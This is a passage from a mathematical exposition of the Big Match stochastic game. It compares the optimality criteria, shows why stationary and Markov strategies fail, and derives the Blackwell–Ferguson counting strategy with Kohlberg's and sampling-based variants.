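| {7, …, 10} | 129–2,048 | 1/4 | 0.74 |
| {11, …, 15} | 2,049–65,536 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| {16, …, 21} | 65,537–4,194,304 | 1/6 | 0.83 |

The expected payoff of a round in the k-th range is 1 − 1/k. This tends to 1, so the expected running average does too. Player 2 cannot influence this average, so the strategy is uniform ε-optimal for every ε > 0.

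Along every individual play, however, the running average falls to 1/2 or lower infinitely often, because Player 1 draws a stretch of zeros from every set, and a stretch that ends in round 2ʲ⁺¹ makes up half of all the rounds so far. The expected liminf is exactly 1/2, because successive stretches of zeros almost surely end up so far apart that the earlier ones barely affect the average. The strategy is thus not liminf ε-optimal for any ε < 1/2. If Player 1 uses powers of q instead of powers of 2, the average falls to 1/q or lower infinitely often, while the expected average still tends to 1.

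The random factorial blocks described earlier separate the criteria in the same direction, but their dips recur only with probability 1. Here the dips are certain because exactly one draw is made from each set. Venel and Ziliotto give a related example in which the player makes a fresh random choice at dates whose spacing grows rapidly, choosing payoff 0 with probability ε/2 each time, and keeps to that choice until the next date. His expected average is at least 1 − ε over every sufficiently long horizon, but in almost every play the realised average is ε or less at arbitrarily late rounds.

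A uniform guarantee covers every sufficiently large game length fixed in advance, but not a length that depends on how the play has gone. Here, if someone fixes a large length, the expected average is close to 1, even if they know Player 1's strategy. But someone who can watch the play and choose when to end it can wait until a stretch of zeros finishes, when Player 1's average is at most 1/2.

The definition only requires N to be finite, so N can also be too large to be of practical use. In this example, Player 1 must play more than 2⁴⁹⁵¹ rounds to bring the expected average up to 0.99.

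Venel and Ziliotto prove that the player can avoid such recurring dips in a broad class of one-player problems. For every ε > 0, he can secure an expected liminf within ε of the uniform value without randomising. The class includes problems with finitely many states in which he receives only imperfect signals about the current state.

### Which guarantee implies which

The relations between the three criteria fit on one line:

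**uniform ε-optimal ⟹ limsup ε-optimal ⟸ liminf ε-optimal**

The previous section covers the right arrow. For the left arrow, suppose that σ is uniform ε-optimal. Then E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε for all large n, so limsup E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε. By the Fatou argument in the previous section, E[limsup r̄ₙ] ≥ limsup E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v − ε.

No other implication holds in general. Four strategies for the game in which Player 1 picks his own payoffs show this for every ε between 0 and 1/2:

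| Strategy of Player 1 | Limsup ε-optimal | Liminf ε-optimal | Uniform ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pick 0 for m² rounds after a press in round m | yes | yes | no |
| Draw one stretch of zeros from each set | yes | no | yes |
| Alternate factorial blocks of zeros and ones | yes | no | no |

Neither of the two stronger criteria can therefore replace the other, and Hansen and colleagues require both before they call a strategy ε-optimal in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*. Mertens and Neyman's strategies for finite stochastic games satisfy both. Much of the earlier literature stated results only for limiting averages, but Neyman notes that the strategies in those proofs, including Blackwell and Ferguson's for the Big Match, also work uniformly over long horizons.

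The liminf and uniform guarantees require separate estimates. Hansen and colleagues divide the Big Match into long epochs and call an epoch bad if Player 2 declares clearly more than half of its rounds unsafe while the game is still live. For the liminf guarantee, they show that the share of rounds in bad epochs tends to 0 with probability 1 against every opponent. For the uniform guarantee, they show that the expected share is at most ε from some round on, with the same round for all opponents.

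## Why optimal, stationary and Markov strategies fail in the Big Match

In the infinite Big Match, Player 1 can guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to 1/2, but not 1/2 itself. If his strategy ignores Player 2's past declarations, he cannot guarantee more than 0. Both impossibility results hold even under the limsup criterion, and therefore also under the liminf and uniform criteria.

### No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2

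Suppose Player 2 declares every round unsafe. If Player 1's strategy assigns probability 0 to stopping in every round along this history, he continues forever, his payoff is 0 in every round, and his limsup is 0.

Otherwise there is a first round t in which he stops with some probability p > 0. Player 2 can then declare rounds 1 to t − 1 unsafe, declare round t safe, and toss a fair coin in every later round. With probability p, Player 1 stops in round t and gets 0 forever. With probability 1 − p, the game continues and his expected limsup is 1/2 because of the coin tosses. The finitely many rounds up to t don't affect the limsup, so its overall expectation is (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2.

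Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth (2018), in *Simplifying optimal strategies in limsup and liminf stochastic games*, report that Blackwell and Ferguson credited a similar proof to Lester Dubins. Player 1 can make his loss as small as he likes by reducing p, but he cannot make it zero. If his strategy is limsup 0.01-optimal, then (1 − p)/2 must be at least 0.49, so p is at most 0.02. This bound applies to Player 1's first attempt to stop even if Player 2 has already declared a thousand rounds unsafe and stopping would have been right in all of them.

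### A constant stopping probability

Suppose Player 1 uses a stationary strategy with stopping probability p. If p = 0, Player 2 declares every round unsafe and Player 1 gets 0 forever. If p > 0, Player 2 declares every round safe. The game is still live after n rounds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so with probability 1 Player 1 eventually stops in a safe round. In both cases his limsup is 0 with probability 1. Every stationary strategy therefore guarantees no more than 0, the lowest payoff, and Hansen and colleagues call such strategies *worthless*.

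This includes the strategies that are optimal under discounting. At the discount rate λ = 0.01, the optimal stopping probability is λ/(1+λ) = 1/101. Against an opponent who always declares safe, Player 1 receives 1 in round t if he has not stopped by then, which has probability (100/101)ᵗ. His expected total over n rounds is therefore

100·(1 − (100/101)ⁿ),

which stays below 100 however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 rounds it is 99.995, an average of about 0.1.

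| Rounds | Expected average if Player 2 always declares safe | Expected average if Player 2 always declares unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.630 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

The two averages add up to 1 because a round's payoff is 1 against "always safe" exactly when it would be 0 against "always unsafe". At the discount rate 0.01, the strategy averages 1/2 against each opponent. If the true rate is 0.001, it averages only 1/11 against "always safe". A smaller λ only delays the problem, since the strategy's expected total payoff against "always safe" never exceeds 1/λ.

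One-player problems are much easier. Neyman notes that a finite Markov decision process always has a stationary strategy that is optimal for the long-run average. Player 1 faces such a problem if Player 2 commits to a stationary strategy, and in the Big Match Player 1 can secure an expected payoff of 1/2 without knowing which one. In the strategy that Grand-Clément and Vieille give, he stops with probability 1/2 in the first round and otherwise continues forever. If Player 2 declares each round unsafe with probability q, stopping is worth q and continuing is worth 1 − q, so Player 1 expects 1/2 whatever q is.

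This rule is a Markov strategy, and an opponent who can change his behaviour defeats it by declaring the first round safe and every later round unsafe. Player 1 then gets 0 in the long run whether he stops or not.

### A schedule of stopping probabilities

Player 2 can use the same trick against every Markov strategy. Such a strategy fixes Player 1's schedule in advance, so the chance that he stops in any given round does not depend on what Player 2 declares. The strategy is therefore equivalent to drawing the stopping round at random before play begins.

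The chances of stopping in rounds 1, 2, 3, … add up to at most 1. For any δ > 0, there is therefore a round N after which the remaining chance of ever stopping, assessed before play begins, is at most δ. In the proof that Flesch and colleagues gave in 2002, Player 2 declares rounds 1 to N safe and all later rounds unsafe. Play can then end up in three ways:

- Player 1 stops by round N, in a safe round, and gets 0 forever.
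- Player 1 stops after round N, in an unsafe round, and gets 1 forever. The probability of this is at most δ.
- Player 1 never stops, and every round after N pays 0.

The expected limsup is at most δ. Player 2 can choose δ as small as he likes, so the strategy guarantees only 0. The next table shows this reply against four schedules.

| Stopping probability in round t | Safe rounds before the switch | Stops in a safe round | Stops in an unsafe round | Never stops | Expected limsup |
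|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 if t = 1, then 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/(t+1)² | 49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1/(t+1) | 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1/101 | 463 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Against the schedule 1/(t+1)², Player 2 has good replies but no best one. If Player 2 switches after N rounds, Player 1's expected payoff is 1/(2(N+1)), so switching later is always better for Player 2. But if Player 2 never switches, Player 1 survives all the safe rounds with probability 1/2 and then has an average payoff of 1.

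When Player 2 replies this way, the running average converges in every play, so the limsup and the liminf agree. The strategy also fails at long finite horizons. Over n rounds, Player 1's expected total is at most N + δn, so his expected average is at most 2δ whenever n ≥ N/δ.

Optimal and Markov strategies fail even under a far more lenient payoff. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth take the limsup of the individual stage payoffs, so Player 1's payoff is 1 if he receives 1 infinitely often, however rarely. This raises the value of the game to 1, but they prove that Player 1 still has no optimal strategy and that no Markov strategy is ε-optimal for ε < 1/2. The reply above gives a stronger bound. Since the stage payoffs are eventually constant in all three cases, Markov strategies guarantee only 0 here as well.

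Player 2 has to know the schedule to choose N. In Neyman's proof, Player 1 replies to any fixed strategy of Player 2 with a Markov strategy that earns at least 1/2. So if Player 1 were limited to Markov strategies, the game would have no value, because he could guarantee only 0 but Player 2 could not hold him below 1/2.

### The sunk-cost argument

Hansen and colleagues describe a tempting but mistaken argument that every strategy for Player 1 is worthless. Player 1 cannot change past payoffs, so the best way to play from any round onward should not depend on them. A Markov strategy should then do as well as any other strategy, and all Markov strategies are worthless.

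The conclusion is false, because Blackwell and Ferguson found ε-optimal strategies that respond to the count of past declarations. But the premise about payoffs is correct. If the game is still live in round 1,001, it has the same rules and value as in round 1, and the first thousand payoffs have no effect on the long-run average. Player 1 could switch to a new plan then and guarantee 0.49.

Player 1 cannot safely restart his plan again and again. He would lose nothing by restarting an optimal plan, but a nearly optimal plan falls slightly short of the value, and the shortfalls add up over repeated restarts.

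For example, one of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategies guarantees 0.49 and, if every round is safe, stops within the first thousand rounds with probability 0.019. Suppose Player 1 uses it but starts again from the beginning every thousand rounds. If Player 2 always declares safe, the probability that Player 1 has stopped is 1/2 after 36 blocks and 0.99 after 240. He eventually stops in a safe round with probability 1 and gets 0, even though the strategy he begins at each restart would guarantee 0.49 if he followed it without restarting.

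A short calculation shows what he must do instead. Suppose a strategy guarantees g and stops in the first round with probability p. Let g′ be the amount it guarantees from the second round on if the first was safe and Player 1 continued. Player 2 can declare the first round safe and then hold Player 1 as close to g′ as he likes, so g ≤ (1 − p)g′, or

g′ ≥ g/(1 − p).

If g and p are both positive, g′ is larger than g, so if Player 1 risks stopping in a safe round and the game continues, his strategy must then guarantee more than it did before. A stationary strategy has g′ = g, so either g = 0 or p = 0. If g = 1/2 and p > 0, g′ would have to exceed the value of the game, which is impossible. This gives another proof that Player 1 cannot guarantee 1/2 if he ever risks stopping.

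In *Improving strategies in stochastic games*, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze call a strategy *improving* if, after some history, it guarantees more than it did at the start of play from the same state. They prove that for any non-improving strategy in a finite stochastic game, some Markov strategy guarantees at least as much, and for every ε > 0 some stationary strategy guarantees as much to within ε. In the Big Match, Markov strategies guarantee only the lowest possible payoff, so the same is true of every non-improving strategy.

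Player 1 needs the past declarations to judge how much more risk he can take, even though they don't predict what Player 2 will do next. Suppose his strategy is limsup 0.01-optimal. If Player 2 declares only safe rounds, the total probability that Player 1 ever stops must be at most 0.02, because Player 2 could switch to tossing a coin at any time and hold Player 1's expected payoff to half the probability that he hasn't yet stopped. If Player 2 declares only unsafe rounds, Player 1 earns nothing unless he stops, so he must stop with probability at least 0.49. A Markov strategy ignores past declarations, so it stops with the same total probability in both cases and can't meet both requirements.

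### Games with an optimal strategy

The sunk-cost argument is much closer to correct in games where Player 1 has an optimal strategy. An optimal strategy cannot be improving, since no strategy guarantees more than the value. In *Simplifying optimal strategies in stochastic games*, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1998) prove that a player who has any optimal strategy under the average payoff, however complicated, also has an optimal Markov strategy and, for every ε > 0, a stationary ε-optimal strategy.

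Their proof uses a one-round game in which the payoff is the value of the state that play reaches next. For the live state of the Big Match, it looks like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Stop** | 0 | 1 |

Under an optimal strategy, the expected value of the next state must be at least the current value, whatever Player 2 does. If Player 1 stops with probability p, this expectation is (1 − p)/2 against "safe", which is below the current value of 1/2 unless p = 0. An optimal strategy would therefore have to continue forever, but then an opponent who always declares "unsafe" would give Player 1 a payoff of 0.

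In games that do have an optimal strategy, the actions that pass this test are good enough in the long run. Flesch and colleagues restrict Player 1 to these actions and build the Markov strategy from optimal play in finite games. Player 1 plays an optimal strategy for the one-round game, then one for the two-round game, then one for the three-round game, and so on. Without the restriction, the same construction fails badly in the Big Match. After only six rounds, all of them safe, the game is still live with probability 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/24.

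Changing one entry of the Big Match can give Player 1 an optimal strategy. In the modified game from the 2002 paper by Flesch and colleagues, an attempt to stop in a safe round pays 0 in that round, but play continues.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 1 this round, and play goes on | 0 this round, and play goes on |
| **Stop** | 0 this round, and play goes on | 1 in this and every later round |

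The value is now 1. A stationary strategy that stops with probability ε guarantees 1 − ε, but none guarantees 1, because if the stopping probability is positive, Player 1 loses that share of the safe rounds, and if it is zero, Player 2 can declare every round unsafe.

The Markov strategy that stops with probability 1/n in round n is optimal. If Player 2 declares unsafe in a share of rounds that does not tend to 0, the stopping probabilities in those rounds have an infinite sum, so Player 1 is certain to stop in one of them and get 1 forever. If the share of unsafe rounds tends to 0, nearly all rounds are safe and Player 1 continues in nearly all of those, so his average tends to 1. He may stop in infinitely many safe rounds, but each time he loses only that round's payoff, and these rounds become too rare to affect the average. In the Big Match, he gets 0 forever the first time he stops in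 a safe round.

The 2002 paper arranges the possibilities in a chain, where each term means that Player 1 has a strategy of that kind, for every ε > 0 where ε appears:

**stationary optimal ⟹ Markov optimal ⟺ optimal ⟹ stationary ε-optimal ⟹ Markov ε-optimal ⟹ ε-optimal**

None of the one-way implications in the chain can be reversed. In another game in the paper, with two live states and value 1, Markov strategies come within any ε of the value, while stationary strategies guarantee only 0. In the Big Match, Player 1 has only the last item in the chain.

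The chain refers to liminf E[r̄ₙ] and also holds for uniform optimality. The Markov strategy in the 1998 proof is also optimal for the expected limsup. For the expected liminf, Flesch and colleagues call the existence of an optimal Markov strategy "not straightforward", even when the player has another kind of optimal strategy.

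## The Blackwell–Ferguson counting strategy

To do well in the infinite Big Match, Player 1 must let Player 2's past declarations affect his stopping probability. In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson found that one number is enough for this, the difference between the counts of safe and unsafe rounds so far. Their strategy has three steps:

- Before the first round, Player 1 chooses a positive integer N and sets a counter m to N.
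- In each round, he stops with probability 1/(m+1)² and otherwise continues.
- If he continued, he adds 1 to the counter after a safe round and subtracts 1 after an unsafe one.

Here N is the counter's starting value, not the stage from which a uniform guarantee holds. The counter cannot go below 0, because the stopping probability is 1 at m = 0.

Renault gives the strategy in this form, and the student paper *Mathematics In Depth* reports the same formula from the 1968 article. Blackwell and Ferguson described the Big Match as a prediction game in which Player 2 picks 0 or 1 each day and Player 1 tries to guess the number. Guessing 0 corresponds to continuing, and a day when Player 2 picks 0 is a safe round.

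When the counter is high, Player 1 has been doing well and has little reason to take a risk. When it is low, his payoffs have been poor, but Player 2 has also been taking a large risk, as Renault points out, because Player 1 could have won permanently by stopping in any of those unsafe rounds.

The counter depends only on Player 2's past declarations. He can calculate it himself, so he knows Player 1's stopping probability in every round and can choose his next declaration accordingly. Only the outcome of Player 1's next random draw is unknown to him.

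Suppose N = 3 and Player 2 declares the first six rounds unsafe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe.

| Round | Counter | Stopping probability | Declaration | Chance that the game is still live | Chance that Player 1 stops in this round | Payoff if he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/16 | unsafe | 1 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/9 | unsafe | 0.938 | 0.104 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | safe | 0.833 | 0.208 | 0 |
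| 4 | 2 | 1/9 | unsafe | 0.625 | 0.069 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 | unsafe | 0.556 | 0.139 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | safe | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0 |

Player 1 stops in an unsafe round with probability 1/16 + 5/48 + 5/72 + 5/36 = 3/8, which is also his expected long-run average. If Player 2 had declared round 6 unsafe, his expected average would have been 19/24, or about 0.79. With N = 3, no sequence of declarations can bring it below 3/8.

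### Why the stopping probability is 1/(m+1)²

For a general N, the guarantee is N/(2(N+1)). To prove it, assign the number

V(m) = m/(2(m+1))

to a live game whose counter is at m, and assign a stopped game its permanent payoff, 0 or 1. Let p = 1/(m+1)², so that 1 − p = m(m+2)/(m+1)². If m ≥ 1 and Player 2 declares the round safe, the expected number after the round is

(1−p)·V(m+1) = m(m+2)/(m+1)² · (m+1)/(2(m+2)) = m/(2(m+1)) = V(m).

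If he declares it unsafe, the expected number is

p + (1−p)·V(m−1) = 1/(m+1)² + m(m+2)/(m+1)² · (m−1)/(2m) = (m²+m)/(2(m+1)²) = V(m).

At m = 0, Player 1 stops for certain and gets 0 or 1, which is at least V(0) = 0. The expected number therefore never falls, whatever Player 2 declares, so it is at least V(N) after any number of rounds.

Let W be the probability that Player 1 has stopped in an unsafe round by a given time, and let L be the probability that he has stopped in a safe one. The game is still live with probability 1 − W − L, and V(m) is always below 1/2, so

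W + (1 − W − L)/2 ≥ N/(2(N+1)).

The left side equals 1/2 − (L − W)/2 and the right side equals 1/2 − 1/(2(N+1)), so the inequality is equivalent to L − W ≤ 1/(N+1). The probability of a wrong stop therefore exceeds that of a right one by at most 1/(N+1), however Player 2 plays.

By the sunk-cost argument, a strategy that guarantees g and risks a stop with probability p must guarantee at least g/(1−p) after a safe round. The calculation for a safe round shows that V(m+1) is exactly V(m)/(1−p), so the guarantee rises by the smallest possible amount. In exchange, the guarantee falls from V(m) to V(m−1) after an unsafe round.

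The strategy from the earlier example, which guarantees 0.49, has N = 49. After a thousand safe rounds, its counter is at 1,049, and it stops in the next round with a probability of about 1 in 1.1 million. Restarting it would reset the counter to 49 and raise this probability to 1 in 2,500, so repeated restarts end in a wrong stop with probability 1.

The square in the formula may look arbitrary, but the balancing requirement determines it. Suppose Player 1 wants some stopping rule p(m) and some numbers V(m), with V(0) = 0, that balance exactly for every m ≥ 1:

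- after a safe round, V(m) = (1−p)·V(m+1);
- after an unsafe round, 1 − V(m) = (1−p)·(1 − V(m−1)).

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V(m+1)·(1 − V(m)) = V(m)·(1 − V(m−1)).

This product is therefore the same for every m, and since V(0) = 0, it equals V(1). Hence V(m+1) = V(1)/(1 − V(m)), so only V(1) remains to be chosen. If V(1) is more than 1/4, the values increase until they exceed 1, which is impossible for a guarantee. If V(1) is less than 1/4, they converge to a limit below 1/2. They converge to 1/2 only when V(1) = 1/4, which gives V(m) = m/(2(m+1)), with values 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5, … from m = 1. The stopping probability is then 1 − V(m)/V(m+1) = 1/(m+1)².

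Other rules can be nearly optimal without balancing exactly, but the stopping probability must not fall too slowly as the counter rises. If it were 1/(m+1) instead of 1/(m+1)², the game would still be live after n rounds with probability N/(N+n) against an opponent who always declares "safe". This tends to 0, so Player 1 would be certain to stop in a safe round eventually.

### The liminf and limsup guarantees

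The running average can keep oscillating only if Player 1 never stops, and in that case the counter prevents the average from falling much below 1/2.

Suppose the game is still live after n rounds, of which S were safe. The counter is then N + S − (n − S), and it cannot be negative, so S ≥ (n − N)/2. Since Player 1 has received one point for each safe round,

r̄ₙ = S/n ≥ 1/2 − N/(2n).

For example, with N = 9, a live game of 90 rounds contains at least 41 safe ones. The lower bound on the fraction of safe rounds tends to 1/2 as the number of rounds grows, so if Player 1 never stops, the liminf of his running average is at least 1/2.

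The expected liminf is therefore at least the probability of ever stopping in an unsafe round plus half the probability of never stopping. The inequality for W and L holds after every number of rounds, so it also holds in the limit, and

E[liminf r̄ₙ] ≥ N/(2(N+1)) = 1/2 − 1/(2(N+1)).

The strategy is thus liminf ε-optimal, and therefore also limsup ε-optimal, whenever N + 1 ≥ 1/(2ε).

With N = 9, Player 1 guarantees an expected liminf of 0.45. The next table shows the outcome against six opponents.

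| Player 2's declarations | Stops in an unsafe round | Stops in a safe round | Never stops | Expected long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A fair coin each round | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doubling blocks, starting with a safe round | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Nine unsafe rounds, then a safe one | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
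| Safe and unsafe in alternation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |

The doubling blocks, which hold a player who never stops to a liminf of 1/3, do not help Player 2 against the counting strategy. The sixth block consists of 32 unsafe rounds, and the counter falls from 20 to 0 before the block ends. Player 1 therefore stops by round 52, and if he reaches that round, he is right to stop there.

The opponents in the last two rows play very different sequences, but both hold Player 1 to exactly 0.45. Since the numbers V(m) balance exactly for m ≥ 1, Player 1 gets more than V(N) only if Player 2 declares "unsafe" while the counter is at 0 or if the game has a chance of going on forever. If a sequence keeps the counter below some fixed level, Player 1 is certain to stop, so a sequence that also never declares "unsafe" at 0 holds him to exactly V(N). Therefore, no better guarantee can be proved for this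 strategy without a larger N.

### The uniform guarantee

The counting strategy also gives an explicit bound for every finite horizon, which the liminf guarantee does not. Renault's proof uses a fictitious payoff Xₜ for each round t, equal to 1/2 if Player 1 has not stopped by the end of round t and to his permanent payoff otherwise. The expectation of Xₜ is W + (1 − W − L)/2, with W and L evaluated after round t, so it is at least N/(2(N+1)) in every round.

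The real payoff differs from the fictitious one only while Player 1 continues. A safe round then pays 1 instead of 1/2, and the counter goes up by 1. An unsafe round pays 0 instead of 1/2, and the counter goes down by 1. In both cases the difference rₜ − Xₜ is half the change in the counter. From the stopping round on, the two payoffs are equal and the counter stays where it is. When the differences are added up, the intermediate counter values cancel, leaving

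r₁ + … + rₙ = X₁ + … + Xₙ + (m − N)/2,

where m is the counter's last value. Since m is never negative, the real total is at most N/2 points below the fictitious one. Dividing by n and taking expectations gives

E[r̄ₙ] ≥ N/(2(N+1)) − N/(2n)

for every n and every strategy of Player 2, including one that he designs for that particular n.

With N = 9 the bound is 0.45 − 4.5/n. The strategy therefore guarantees Player 1 an expected average payoff of at least 0.44 in any game of 450 rounds or more, so it is uniformly 0.06-optimal with a deadline of 450. If he knew the exact length of the game, he could secure 0.5, so not knowing it lowers the average he can guarantee by at most 0.06 in these games.

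A larger N improves the long-run guarantee but delays it. The following table shows the lower bound at three horizons, with negative values replaced by 0 because payoffs cannot be negative.

| N | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.405 | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 49 | 0.245 | 0.466 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
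| 999 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

The last limit is 0.4995. For N = 999, the bound gives no guarantee for the first thousand rounds, when a player with a high counter rarely stops and Player 2 can declare every round unsafe at little risk.

If Player 1 knows only that the game will last at least n rounds, a good choice is N close to √n − 1. His guarantee then falls short of 1/2 by 1/√n − 1/(2n) at n rounds, and by less in longer games. For example, N = 99 guarantees him a payoff within 0.01 of the value in any game of at least 9,900 rounds. The number of rounds needed grows like 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε makes it about four times as large.

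The bound also covers discounting. Since r̄ₙ has the weight λ²n(1−λ)ⁿ⁻¹ in the discounted payoff, applying the bound to each running average costs N/(2n) times that weight, and these costs add up to Nλ/2. At every discount rate λ, the expected discounted payoff is therefore at least

N/(2(N+1)) − Nλ/2.

With N = 9 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 0.4455, the same as for a game of 1,000 rounds. The two match because, for any nonincreasing weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … that add up to 1, the same summation by parts gives a loss of Nw₁/2. The first weight is 1/n for a plain average over n rounds and λ under discounting, so for a given N the bound depends only on the weight of the first round.

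### Kohlberg's geometric variant

Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, built on this work to show that absorbing games in general have a value. The strategy he used lets the stopping probability fall geometrically as the counter rises. In the form that Hansen and colleagues give in *The Big Match in Small Space*, Player 1 picks a small number ξ between 0 and 1 and starts a counter j at 0. He updates it as before, by +1 after a safe round and −1 after an unsafe one, and stops with probability

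- ξ²(1−ξ)ʲ if j > 0;
- ξ² if j ≤ 0.

This counter can become negative, because Player 1 never stops with a probability above ξ². He therefore reacts much more slowly to a run of unsafe rounds. The next table compares this rule for ξ = 0.05 with Blackwell and Ferguson's rule for N = 9. Both guarantee 0.45 in the limit.

| Safe rounds minus unsafe rounds so far | Stopping probability, N = 9 | Stopping probability, ξ = 0.05 |
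|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 50 | 0.00028 | 0.00019 |
| 100 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

Hansen and colleagues prove the guarantee for a closely related rule by pairing wrong stops with right ones, and the same argument works here. We fix a level d and consider only the rounds in which the counter would move between d and d+1 if Player 1 continued. A safe round moves it up and an unsafe round moves it down. Since the counter moves one step at a time, its upward and downward crossings of this gap must alternate.

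For d ≥ 0, the first crossing is upward, in a safe round, and Player 1 wrongly stops there with probability at most ξ²(1−ξ)ᵈ. Each later upward crossing follows a downward one, where stopping would have been right. The counter is one step higher at the downward crossing, so Player 1's stopping probability there is 1−ξ times what it is at the upward one, but the game is at least as likely to be live. The chance of a wrong stop at the later crossing is therefore at most 1/(1−ξ) times the chance of a right stop at the earlier one.

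For d < 0, the first crossing is downward and the stopping probability is ξ² in both directions. Every possible wrong stop is then preceded by a possible right stop that is at least as likely.

Adding up over all levels, the unpaired first crossings contribute at most ξ²·(1 + (1−ξ) + (1−ξ)² + …) = ξ. With W and L as before, this gives

L ≤ ξ + W/(1−ξ).

Multiplying by 1−ξ and rearranging gives L − W ≤ ξ(1−ξ) + ξL < 2ξ, so W + (1 − W − L)/2 > 1/2 − ξ.

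For the liminf guarantee, Player 1 must also do well in plays where he never stops. If the counter is at or below some fixed level infinitely often, his stopping probability in those rounds has a positive lower bound, so he eventually stops with probability 1. Therefore, if he never stops, the counter almost surely tends to infinity. Safe rounds then outnumber unsafe ones from some point on, so the liminf is at least 1/2. The expected liminf is therefore at least 1/2 − ξ.

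The identity between real and fictitious payoffs gives a uniform guarantee as well, but now the last counter value can be negative. To bring it down to −k, Player 2 must get through at least k unsafe rounds in which Player 1 stops with probability ξ², and the chance that the game survives them is at most (1−ξ²)ᵏ. Summing over k shows that the counter ends less than 1/ξ² below zero on average, so

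E[r̄ₙ] ≥ 1/2 − ξ − 1/(2ξ²n).

For ξ = 0.05 this ensures 0.44 only from round 20,000 on, compared with round 450 for N = 9. Round 20,000 may be later than necessary, but the strategy does take longer to ensure 0.44 than Blackwell and Ferguson's rule with N = 9. If Player 2 declares every round unsafe, Player 1 takes 400 rounds on average to stop, and his expected average payoff at round 450 is only 0.40. Under Blackwell and Ferguson's rule, he would have stopped by round 10.

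The geometric rule has the advantage that the stopping probabilities at any two neighbouring levels from 0 up have the same ratio, 1−ξ. The pairing argument uses only this ratio and the small total risk at first crossings, so it does not need the exact balance that ties the square rule to the payoffs of the Big Match. Hansen and colleagues later ran a modified version on random samples of Player 2's declarations instead of the full count.

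### Blackwell and Ferguson's second theorem

The 1968 article contains two theorems with ε-optimal strategies for Player 1. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, by Hansen and colleagues, compares the information these strategies use. In both theorems, Player 1 remembers the difference between the numbers of safe and unsafe rounds. The strategies in the first theorem use only this difference, while those in the second may also use a clock, meaning the number of the current round.

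A clock lets Player 1 treat the same count differently at different times. With N = 9, the first theorem's strategy stops with probability 1/100 whenever the count is zero, whether two rounds have passed or two million, but a clock-dependent strategy could be more cautious in one case than in the other.

Using the clock as well as the count cannot raise what Player 1 can guarantee in the infinite game, since the count alone lets him guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as he likes. The clock also cannot replace the count, because a strategy that uses only the clock is a Markov strategy and therefore worthless. The clock becomes more useful when Player 1 cannot store the full count, which can take 2T + 1 values over T rounds if the counter can move in both directions.

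## Sampling strategies that secure the limsup but not the liminf

To use the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy for T rounds, Player 1 has to store a count that can be as large as T, which takes about log₂ T bits. He needs far less memory if he counts declarations only in a small random sample of rounds. Hansen and colleagues construct such a strategy in *The Big Match in Small Space*. It secures the limsup to within any ε > 0, however thinly Player 1 spreads his samples over time. But if he spreads them too thinly, his liminf guarantee drops to 0.

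### How the strategy works

Player 1 divides the game into epochs numbered 1, 2, 3, …. He chooses a function F with F(1) = 1 and F(i+1) ≥ 2F(i), and epoch i lasts about F(i) rounds on average. He also chooses a small number ξ between 0 and 1. Epoch i has i sub-epochs, and in each of them he plays as follows:

- He sets a counter ℓ to 0.
- Before each round, he secretly decides at random whether to sample it. The probability is i³/F(i).
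- If he does not sample the round, he continues and leaves the counter unchanged.
- If he samples it, he stops with probability ξ⁴(1−ξ)ⁱ⁺ˡ, where the exponent is i + ℓ, or with probability ξ⁴ if i + ℓ is zero or negative. If he continues, he adds 1 to the counter after a safe declaration and subtracts 1 after an unsafe one.
- After i² samples, the sub-epoch ends.

The stopping rule is Kohlberg's geometric rule with ξ⁴ in place of ξ² and i added to the exponent. The added i makes Player 1 more cautious at the beginning of each later sub-epoch.

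Suppose F(i) = 2ⁱ. Epoch 20 then lasts about a million rounds, and Player 1 samples one round in 131. Each of its 20 sub-epochs contains 400 samples and lasts about 52,000 rounds. For epochs 2 to 9, the formula i³/2ⁱ exceeds 1, so he samples every round, which makes no difference in the long run.

Player 1 has to remember the numbers of the current epoch and sub-epoch, the number of samples so far in the sub-epoch, the counter, and whether he will sample the next round. These have at most 4i⁵ combinations of values in epoch i, and at most 4i⁶ in all epochs through epoch i. He does not need to store the stage number, because the number of samples indicates roughly how much time has passed. At a rate of one in 131, it takes about 52,000 rounds to collect 400 samples. If he sampled exactly every 131st round instead, he would have to count the rounds between samples, and in later epochs that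 count would need much more memory than everything else.

### Why the sample must be random and hidden

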